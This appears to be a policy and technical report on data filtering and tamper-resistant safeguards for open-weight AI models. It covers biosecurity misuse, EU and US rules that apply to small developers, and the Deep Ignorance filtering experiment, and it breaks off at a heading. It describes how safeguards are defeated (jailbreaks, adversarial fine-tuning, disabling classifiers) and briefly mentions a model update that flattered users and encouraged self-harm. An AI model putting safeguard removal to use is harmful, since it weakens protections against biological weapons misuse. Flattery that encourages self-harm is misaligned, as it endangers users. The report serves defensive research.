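# Filtered Training Data and Tamper-Resistant Safeguards as Public Goods for Open-Weight AI Developers

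## Why do deployment-time filters fail once a model's weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a language model turns a prompt into an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Many Chinese companies and some universities and non-profit groups publish theirs. Hall reported in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (2026) that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Openness has practical benefits. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in that summer, it used a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models had refused to analyse some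 of the malicious code.

The same openness removes most of the safeguards that companies use to keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. These are largely deployment-time filters, which are classifiers and monitors that check prompts and answers while the developer serves the model. A small developer is an organisation that releases weights but has no biosecurity team and trains well below the largest companies' scale. Copying the large companies' filters would not help it much, because they work only where the developer runs the model.

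### A request to a served model

A user who asks for help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus might work at a vaccine laboratory, or might want to cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists this sort of troubleshooting among the things the company restricts, and describes the layers of safeguards applied to such requests.

A fast topical classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, the "safety reasoner", classifies the answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is in a high-risk class. OpenAI has also trained the main model to refuse dangerous requests. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers monitor internal activations, the intermediate values the model computes while answering. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer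 until a separate check clears or blocks it.

OpenAI also monitors accounts. Repeated attempts to get risky help can lead to closer review, tighter blocking, suspension or a ban. The company may notify law enforcement in egregious cases, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Vetted life-science organisations can apply for looser settings.

In OpenAI's tests on severe biology prompts, refusal training alone kept the largest model from giving an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time. The monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky material in its own test set. If the two layers failed independently, about 3 requests in 1,000 would get past both. This figure is only an illustration, because the test sets differ and OpenAI does not report how far training the layers separately makes their failures less alike. OpenAI worries less about a single unsafe answer than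 about persistent attempts. It expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which frequent refusals and bans would hinder.

A company can also loosen or tighten its filters after launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, cutting these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, five of the cases involved dual-use biological research, and Anthropic responded by banning accounts and strengthening its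 safeguards.

None of these safeguards is perfect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many forbidden requests) against GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. But OpenAI could work on fixing each weakness as the testers reported it, because it controlled every running copy of the model.

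### The same request to a downloaded copy

A user who downloads a model runs it on their own hardware, so the question about the virus never reaches the developer. The topical classifier, the safety reasoner and the activation classifiers are separate programs that do not come with the weights. A developer can publish them too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think this is worth doing, but point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the tools are trivial to disable. The developer also has no account to suspend, so the persistent attacker in OpenAI's threat model can try as often as they like.

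The developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to its hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so it restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded. Casper and colleagues count over 3 million downloads of that model a month.

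Refusal training survives the download because its effects are stored in the weights. But anyone who has the weights can use adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore a capability or remove a safeguard. Even techniques designed to resist it have been defeated with fewer than 100 training examples, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated actors. Lack of skill is probably a weaker barrier than it sounds, since one person can remove the safeguards and share the modified model. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes modified text models without safeguards as already widespread.

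When OpenAI assessed its own open release, it assumed that people would remove the model's safeguards. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and then tested that version. It scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed under its "High" threshold for biological risk. The result was reassuring because of the model's limited ability, not its refusals.

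*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness wherever a company sells fine-tuning as a service. In a 2024 experiment, fine-tuning a model on ten adversarial examples through OpenAI's interface compromised its safety training for under $0.20. The objection is sound for refusal training but not for other safeguards, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, keep its classifiers running on the altered model and close the account.

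*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) observes that filters remain useful at deployment, even though they cannot prevent changes to the weights. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter much as OpenAI does. But a user who wants to avoid the filter can run a copy elsewhere.

### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

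Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Annealing, also called midtraining, is a late, shorter phase of pretraining on higher-quality or specialised text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a data-filtering study by the non-profit group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, used 500 billion tokens for the main phase and 50 billion for annealing. The largest developers use trillions. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training teaches it to do both, using far less data. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, and it works the same way whether the developer or a stranger does it.

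Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training affects whether the model gives an answer but does little to the information it would use to answer. Jain and colleagues (2023, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues) wrote that fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that persist, "creating the illusion that they have been modified".

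The small amount of data needed to undo a safeguard is evidence that the safeguard leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place. A hundred examples of a thousand tokens each would come to 100,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the text in O'Brien and colleagues' training run. That is far too little to teach a model virology, so if the model starts answering virology questions again, it must already have had the knowledge. Models can also lose their safety training when someone trains them further on ordinary text unrelated to weapons, which supports the same conclusion. A firm adapting a model to its internal documents may therefore remove safeguards without intending to.

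A safeguard for public weights therefore has to be part of the weights and do more than train the model to refuse. In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes chosen documents before training so that the model never learns their content. Other methods suppress knowledge in ways that are harder to reverse, such as circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on a chosen topic. Researchers compare these methods by their tamper resistance, which is how much compute, data and skill someone who holds the weights needs to undo a safeguard. Casper and colleagues write that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so resistance is always a matter of degree. Users can also restore missing knowledge without any training through in-context retrieval, where they supply the information in the prompt, for instance with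 a search tool.

### Why researchers test safeguards on biology

Biology is the usual test case partly because developers regard it as one of the gravest risks. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biological and chemical risk, meaning they could meaningfully help novices with basic training create known threats. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Neither company claims that a model is enough on its own, and OpenAI notes that the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

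Biology is also a hard case because beneficial and harmful work overlap. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A safeguard that removed all biology from a model would be easy to build, but it would make the model useless to medicine.

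Researchers cannot test openly for dangerous knowledge, since a public exam would spread the information it checked for. Instead, they measure biothreat proxy knowledge, which is harmless biology knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. They reason that a model without the prerequisites is unlikely to have mastered what depends on them. The standard test is WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. One group of questions covers viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy. EleutherAI wrote in a blog post on its filtering study, *Deep Ignorance*, that using proxies allowed it to be fairly open about its data and results. The test also comes with a collection of labelled biology papers that researchers can filter or use in attacks.

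A low WMDP-Bio score is weaker evidence than it may look. The benchmark measures factual knowledge and leaves out other abilities that a real project might need, such as interpreting images or operating software tools. Models can also beat chance without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers yields 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

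### Four kinds of small developer

Small developers differ in how much of a model's training they control, and this decides which safeguards are open to them.

Some developers pretrain from scratch, so they choose all the training text and can filter all of it. EleutherAI does this with models of about 6.9 billion parameters, although it had a government security institute as a partner for its filtering study. Others continue pretraining another organisation's base model, for example on legal texts or on a language that the original covered poorly. They can filter the text they add, but the model has already been trained on whatever the first developer left in.

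A third group of developers only fine-tunes, adapting a finished model to a task. O'Brien and colleagues describe such adaptation to internal data as routine. These developers inherit both the model's knowledge and its safeguards, and can weaken the safeguards by accident.

Academic groups that build biological models can make little use of refusal training, because these models are trained on protein or genome sequences rather than ordinary text and produce sequences instead of replies. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that such models are typically open-weight, and that they are easier to train, share and modify than the leading language models because they are smaller. Many of these tools are freely available, while others depend on licences, trusted-user programmes or filtered datasets, according to *Frontier AI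 Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Several parties may modify a released model in turn. For example, a university may extend a third party's base model, and a company in another country may then fine-tune the result. Casper and colleagues warn that such long supply chains make it difficult to determine who is accountable for harm.

### Safeguards as a public good

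A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Published filtering code is close to a public good, since a thousand developers can run the same code, but the computing time each of them spends running it is not. Offering a safeguard as a public good therefore means paying once to build and test a filter, a classifier or a filtered model, and then making it available to everyone.

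EleutherAI's explanation for why filtering went unstudied for so long also suggests why the market would not supply it on its own. Private companies have the compute and expertise, but competition and the risk of copyright suits discourage them from revealing how they pretrain. Academic and non-profit researchers are freer to publish but historically could not afford the experiments.

Shared safeguards might meet the legal or other expectations placed on small developers without reducing the risk of biological misuse. For example, a developer might apply a published filter, report a low WMDP-Bio score and satisfy a reviewer, while the model's users find the missing information with a search tool. Another developer could fail to meet documentation requirements even though its model is too weak to help anybody. Risk also depends on what else is available. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist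 whom Hall interviewed, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from comparable capabilities. Similarly, a small developer's filtering may do little to reduce risk if people can download an equally capable unfiltered model from the same site.

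## What biosecurity expectations do small open-weight developers face?

As of December 2026, the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require most small developers to protect their models against biological misuse, because the main safety duties in these laws apply to training runs far larger than a small developer can afford. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with the largest companies. Small developers may still have to publish documents about their models, and the platforms, funders and customers they depend on may make demands of their own.

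### How to estimate a model's training compute

The laws measure a training run in operations, the additions and multiplications that the computers carry out. A developer can estimate the total from the number of parameters (weights) in the model and the number of tokens in the training text.

For each token, the model first computes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much, because the software has to trace the error through the model's intermediate values as well as its weights. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter for every token:

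training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The estimate is rough. It omits some of the computation that relates distant words to each other, which grows with the length of the passages the model processes. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the developer should count only the parameters in use. These corrections seldom matter here, because the legal thresholds are at least a factor of ten apart.

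O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text is near the top of what anyone might call a small developer's work, and probably beyond it:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

| Threshold | Operations | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
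|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ | 23% of the threshold | 63 times the threshold |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 0.2% | 63% |
| California and New York: frontier model | 10²⁶ | 0.02% | 6% |

The amount of training text matters as much as the size of the model. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.2 × 10²³ operations, six times the lowest threshold. The larger model would reach the EU's upper threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

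### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission guidelines summarised in its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows for exceptions, both among models that meet these criteria and among those that don't. A biological model that outputs only protein or genome sequences does not meet them, however much compute its training used.

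The duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that places the model on the EU market under its own name. Making a model available for download counts, so an American university that posts its weights for anyone to use can be a provider. Since August 2025, providers have had to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a copyright policy
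- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

A free and open-source release can exempt the developer from all of these except the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and architecture details, let people use, modify and redistribute the model under its licence, and not monetise it. A start-up that publishes weights but charges for some uses may have more paperwork than a university that releases an identical model for free. Neither would have to test for biological knowledge or remove any of it. The 6.9-billion-parameter model probably falls outside these rules altogether.

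The Commission treats a developer who modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That developer then has to document only the changes and the new training data. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original compute would mean more than 5 trillion tokens of further training, which is more than almost any ordinary fine-tuning uses.

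The threshold can be much lower when the original developer has not disclosed its compute. The Commission then uses a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Training an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model on about 79 billion tokens would reach the lower figure. That is about one and a half times the compute of O'Brien and colleagues' training run, so a university group could plausibly reach it by continuing to pretrain a model whose original compute is undisclosed.

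The duties that bear on biosecurity apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, but may argue that the model lacks such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source developers are not exempt. These duties would not apply to the 70-billion-parameter model, which is at 63% of the threshold, unless the Commission designated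 it.

Providers can follow the safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show the Commission that they comply, though doing so is not conclusive evidence. A signatory first sets out how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must complete this process before placing the model on the market.

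BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists filtering and cleaning training data among the Code's examples of suitable safeguards, along with changing the model's behaviour, staging access to it and giving other deployers tools to reduce the risk. The Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how the developer releases the model. For a model with public weights, this comes close to requiring tamper resistance.

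Three of the Code's recitals, the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, also favour shared safeguards. One encourages signatories to develop targeted methods, such as ones that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly harming useful biomedical capabilities. Another recommends sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure to save effort. A third calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, such as exemptions from some reporting. But signatories will often have to match the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. So a company that adopted a free filter in 2025 could not assume it would still be good enough for a new model in 2027.

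The Commission has been able to enforce all of these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California and New York

SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers "catastrophic" risks, in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These include the risk that a model causes such harm by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

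Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Those with less revenue must still publish a transparency report for each model that includes its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

SB 53 has no open-source exemption, but hardly any small developer needs one, because a 70-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the law's compute threshold. The law counts the compute of the original training run together with that of later modifications, so it is unclear whether someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier-scale open-weight model also becomes a frontier developer. If so, even a very small firm would have to publish a transparency report.

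The law does not prescribe data filtering, tamper resistance or any other safeguard. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but sets no particular standards for what they disclose. A developer could describe data filtering in its framework, or just as well describe the deployment-time filters on its hosted service.

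New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. The final version uses California's definition of a covered model (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*) and its revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. As in California, developers above the revenue threshold have the heaviest obligations, which are to implement, publish and follow a framework for their models (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California*).

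New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That wording could matter for open weights, because a downloaded copy can run in New York even if the developer has no business there. The Act still applies only to models above the compute threshold.

Federal opposition makes the future of both laws uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. The outcome matters little to small developers, since the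 laws exempt most of them.

### US federal arrangements in 2026

Under Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order sets no compute or revenue threshold and does not mention biology or open weights. It also states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing.

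*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that, according to three people familiar with the resulting framework, it would not apply to open-weight models at all. If they are right, the exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, not on how dangerous the model is. Outsiders could not check this because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

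The government has also used mandatory export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

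A developer that publishes weights could not respond this way, because it cannot recall the copies. The same condition imposed before release would amount to a ban on publication, because a public download is open to everyone, including foreigners. Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A safeguard in the weights would not satisfy a rule about who may receive them, because foreigners could still download a filtered model.

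Biosecurity does appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
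- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board.

The companies later agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is voluntary and refers to companies that train and deploy frontier models, but sets no compute or revenue threshold. It does not explicitly exempt open-weight models, but no small developer has signed it. A firm with five employees would also struggle to copy its structure, which assumes that separate groups run the controls, check them and oversee the results.

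The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. If lawmakers later extend the standards to other companies, rules that six large firms wrote for their own operations could apply to small developers that lack comparable staff.

Congress could change developers' legal obligations with a new statute, but the pending bills on AI and biology impose no duties unless they pass, and any not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

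### Expectations outside the law

Large companies' safety frameworks influence what reviewers regard as responsible practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares such frameworks with the EU Code, lists frameworks for five of the eight companies it covers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). It lists none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, Chinese companies that publish many of their weights. Most of the written norms therefore come from companies that run their strongest models on their own servers, and the frameworks rely heavily on safeguards that work only on those servers.

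OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is a useful precedent. A small developer could run the same kind of test on its own release, but it would need people who can fine-tune the model well, because a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is.

The developer of a base model can set conditions for those who build on it. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, forbid using the models to develop biological weapons. This gives Meta grounds for legal action against someone who breaks the term, but it does not remove any knowledge from the model. A small developer can meet the condition by passing the same term on to its users, which does not make misuse any harder.

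Hosting platforms decide what they will distribute. Hugging Face encourages developers to publish a model card, which describes a model's training, intended uses and limitations. It also lets developers require users to log in and accept terms before downloading. This gives developers some record of who downloaded the model from the official page, though those users can share the file. A platform could ask for a biological test result as it does for a model card, and this request would reach developers who fall below every legal threshold.

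Funders, unlike platforms, are involved before training starts, so they can require filtered training data as a condition of a grant. A later review could only reject an unfiltered model. The funder would also have to accept the cost of filtering and any loss of useful biology knowledge. Under the June executive order, officials are to look for grant money for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities, but the order attaches no biosecurity condition to federal funding.

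Government buyers can write requirements into a contract, whether or not a law regulates the developer. They might ask for test results, documentation or a model that lacks certain knowledge. An agency that runs the model on its own servers can also add deployment-time filters to its copy, which may be enough for its purposes. The June order is meant to widen access to covered frontier models for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, but it sets no biosecurity terms for buying them.

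### Sorting the expectations by what they require

Many of these expectations assume that the developer controls deployment. Once the weights are public, a developer cannot screen users by nationality, monitor how they use the model or stage their access to it. The same problem affects the accord's requirement to monitor models during deployment and the parts of company frameworks that rely on classifiers and account bans. A developer can only partly meet the EU's duty to report serious incidents. It can report incidents it hears about and release a corrected model, but it cannot make anyone replace the old one.

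Developers can meet other expectations through a property of the weights. The clearest example is the EU Code's requirement for safeguards that suit the form of release and withstand fine-tuning. Pretraining data filtering is a recognised option for meeting it. Another example is a funder's or buyer's demand for a model without particular biological knowledge. A small developer could use a shared filter or a ready-made filtered base model to meet either expectation. But the Code's requirement applies to models with systemic risk, which small developers rarely train, so most of them would have to provide such safeguards only if a contract required it.

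The remaining expectations involve testing or documentation. They include the EU's training summary and technical documentation, California's and New York's transparency reports, and model cards. A developer can meet them with an unfiltered model if it describes the model accurately. Shared tests and templates would save more work here than a shared filter. The EU's risk assessments and the accord's external audits also begin with evidence about the model, but the developer is then expected to fix any problems the assessors find. For a model with public weights, it has to fix them before release.

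## How is biothreat text removed from training data, and what does the model then not know?

Finding the text to remove is the hard part of filtering pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues had to search about 410 million web documents for the main phase of training alone, far more than experts could read. They picked out suspicious documents with a keyword search, which takes little compute, and checked those with a small classifier.

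### Building the filter

Both stages began with the labelled biology papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, of which 24,453 contain biothreat proxy knowledge and 66,360 cover general biology. The team used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to search about 15,000 of the proxy papers for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then used the model to classify whether each term was relevant to biological risk by itself. Finally, they dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178.

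A keyword list ignores context, so it can flag a news report on vaccine prices that shares enough vocabulary with a laboratory protocol. To reduce such errors, the team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text, on 198,184 documents, about a third of them proxy documents. Nearly all the labelled papers were scientific articles, but the same facts can appear online in a lecture or an exam, so the team had a model rewrite papers in those forms. It also added about 60,000 web pages labelled by Llama, so the classifier learned partly from another model's labels and not only from the experts'.

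### Two documents in the filter

Call the number of listed terms in a document *k*, and the classifier's score for it *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier can process only about 8,000 tokens at once, so the software splits longer documents and uses the highest score of any part. The two-stage filter then applies this rule:

remove the document if *k* ≥ 2 and *p* > 0.0105

A simpler, single-stage filter leaves out the classifier:

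remove the document if *k* ≥ 2

A web page with a roast chicken recipe probably contains no listed terms. Even if a hygiene tip included one, *k* would be 1, so both filters would keep the page without using the classifier. A longer page with a section on food poisoning might contain two listed terms. The single-stage filter would then remove the whole page, including the recipe, while the two-stage filter would send it to the classifier.

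A harmless virology article is more likely to be removed. One paper that O'Brien and colleagues list as removed compared small RNA molecules in the blood cells of healthy donors and hepatitis B patients to study how the virus damages the liver. The filter sent it to the classifier because it contained at least two terms on the keyword list, then removed it because the classifier scored it above 0.0105.

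That threshold is so low that, if the score were an accurate probability, the filter would discard documents with little more than a 1% chance of containing proxy knowledge. The team chose a value that removed about 5% of the annealing data because they preferred losing harmless text to missing proxy documents. They also tried a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the keyword list alone. At that threshold, about nine in ten of the documents the keyword list flagged would have stayed in the training data.

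### The training experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained all their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens. They repeated a little text in the filtered training data to replace what the filter had removed. Differences in what the models know can therefore reasonably be attributed to the filtering. Many earlier tests of safeguards altered a finished model, so they could not show what a model would have learned from different data.

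The paper's main comparison is between a "strong" and a "weak" filter, which differ only in the annealing phase:

| Filter | Main pretraining (500 billion tokens) | Annealing (50 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Keyword list only: 8.42% of documents removed | Keyword list only: 9.36% removed |
| Weak | Keyword list only: 8.42% removed | Keyword list and classifier: 4.96% removed |

In the main phase, both filters removed about 35 million documents. In annealing, the strong filter removed about 8.3 million and the weak filter about 4.4 million. The team replaced the documents the weak filter removed with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science in the training data similar.

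Annealing matters more than its length suggests because it contains much more specialised text. Half of the annealing data was ordinary web pages, about 30% was academic papers and encyclopaedia articles, and the rest was questions, instructions and answers. The researchers included more science than a comparable published mixture contains so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for the comparison with filtered models to be informative.

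### Why the researchers rebuilt the test

O'Brien and colleagues tested how often models could answer WMDP-Bio questions using shortcuts, such as picking the longest answer (which scores 46%). They gave three other language models the four answers to each question but not the question itself. The models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing.

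The team made two cleaner versions of the test:

- The robust multiple-choice version drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The model still sees the question and all four answers.
- The cloze version has 1,076 questions and does not show the model the options. Software calculates how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The team dropped questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

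The cloze version is harder, because the model cannot compare the options and rule out the implausible ones. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

The team also used four general tests. MMLU covers 57 school, university and professional subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about everyday objects. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of a description.

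| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple-choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

### What the filtered models know

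On the cloze test, both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On the robust multiple-choice questions, they scored 9 or 10 percentage points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues say their best filters reduce WMDP-Bio scores to near-random chance, which fits the cloze results much better than the multiple-choice ones. The filtered models may have kept enough general biology to rule out a wrong answer, even when they could not have produced the right one.

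Filtering also lowered the score on the 405 discarded questions, from 73% to 57% with the weak filter and 49% with the strong one. It should hardly have changed the score if these questions tested only guesswork. Some of them probably do test knowledge, for instance because only one of the four answers is a true statement. The rebuilt test therefore leaves out some real knowledge along with the shortcuts.

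The low scores could also have come from filtering out examples of multiple-choice questions, which would have left the models unfamiliar with the format. To test this, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after filtering out any proxy biology. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions, so the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. This is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge and not just practice with the format.

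General ability barely changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly lowered it at all. The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA probably means little, since the paper elsewhere reports a score almost 5 points higher for the same unfiltered model. Two other combinations, which used the classifier in the main phase as well, gave similar results. For a developer, whether to filter at all seems to matter more than which of these set-ups to use.

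It is uncertain how far the result applies to stronger models. The team stopped training at 550 billion tokens, once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scores 72%. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a model that people use for serious work.

Longer training also gives a model more chances to learn from documents that the filter misses. In the team's labelled test set, the keyword list caught about 98% of proxy documents. About 3.9 million pretraining documents were above the stricter 0.5 threshold. If, for illustration, all of these were proxy documents and the list had missed another 2%, roughly 79,000 would have stayed in the training data, more than three times as many as in the labelled collection. However, the documents that escape a keyword list are probably less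 technical than the ones it catches, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

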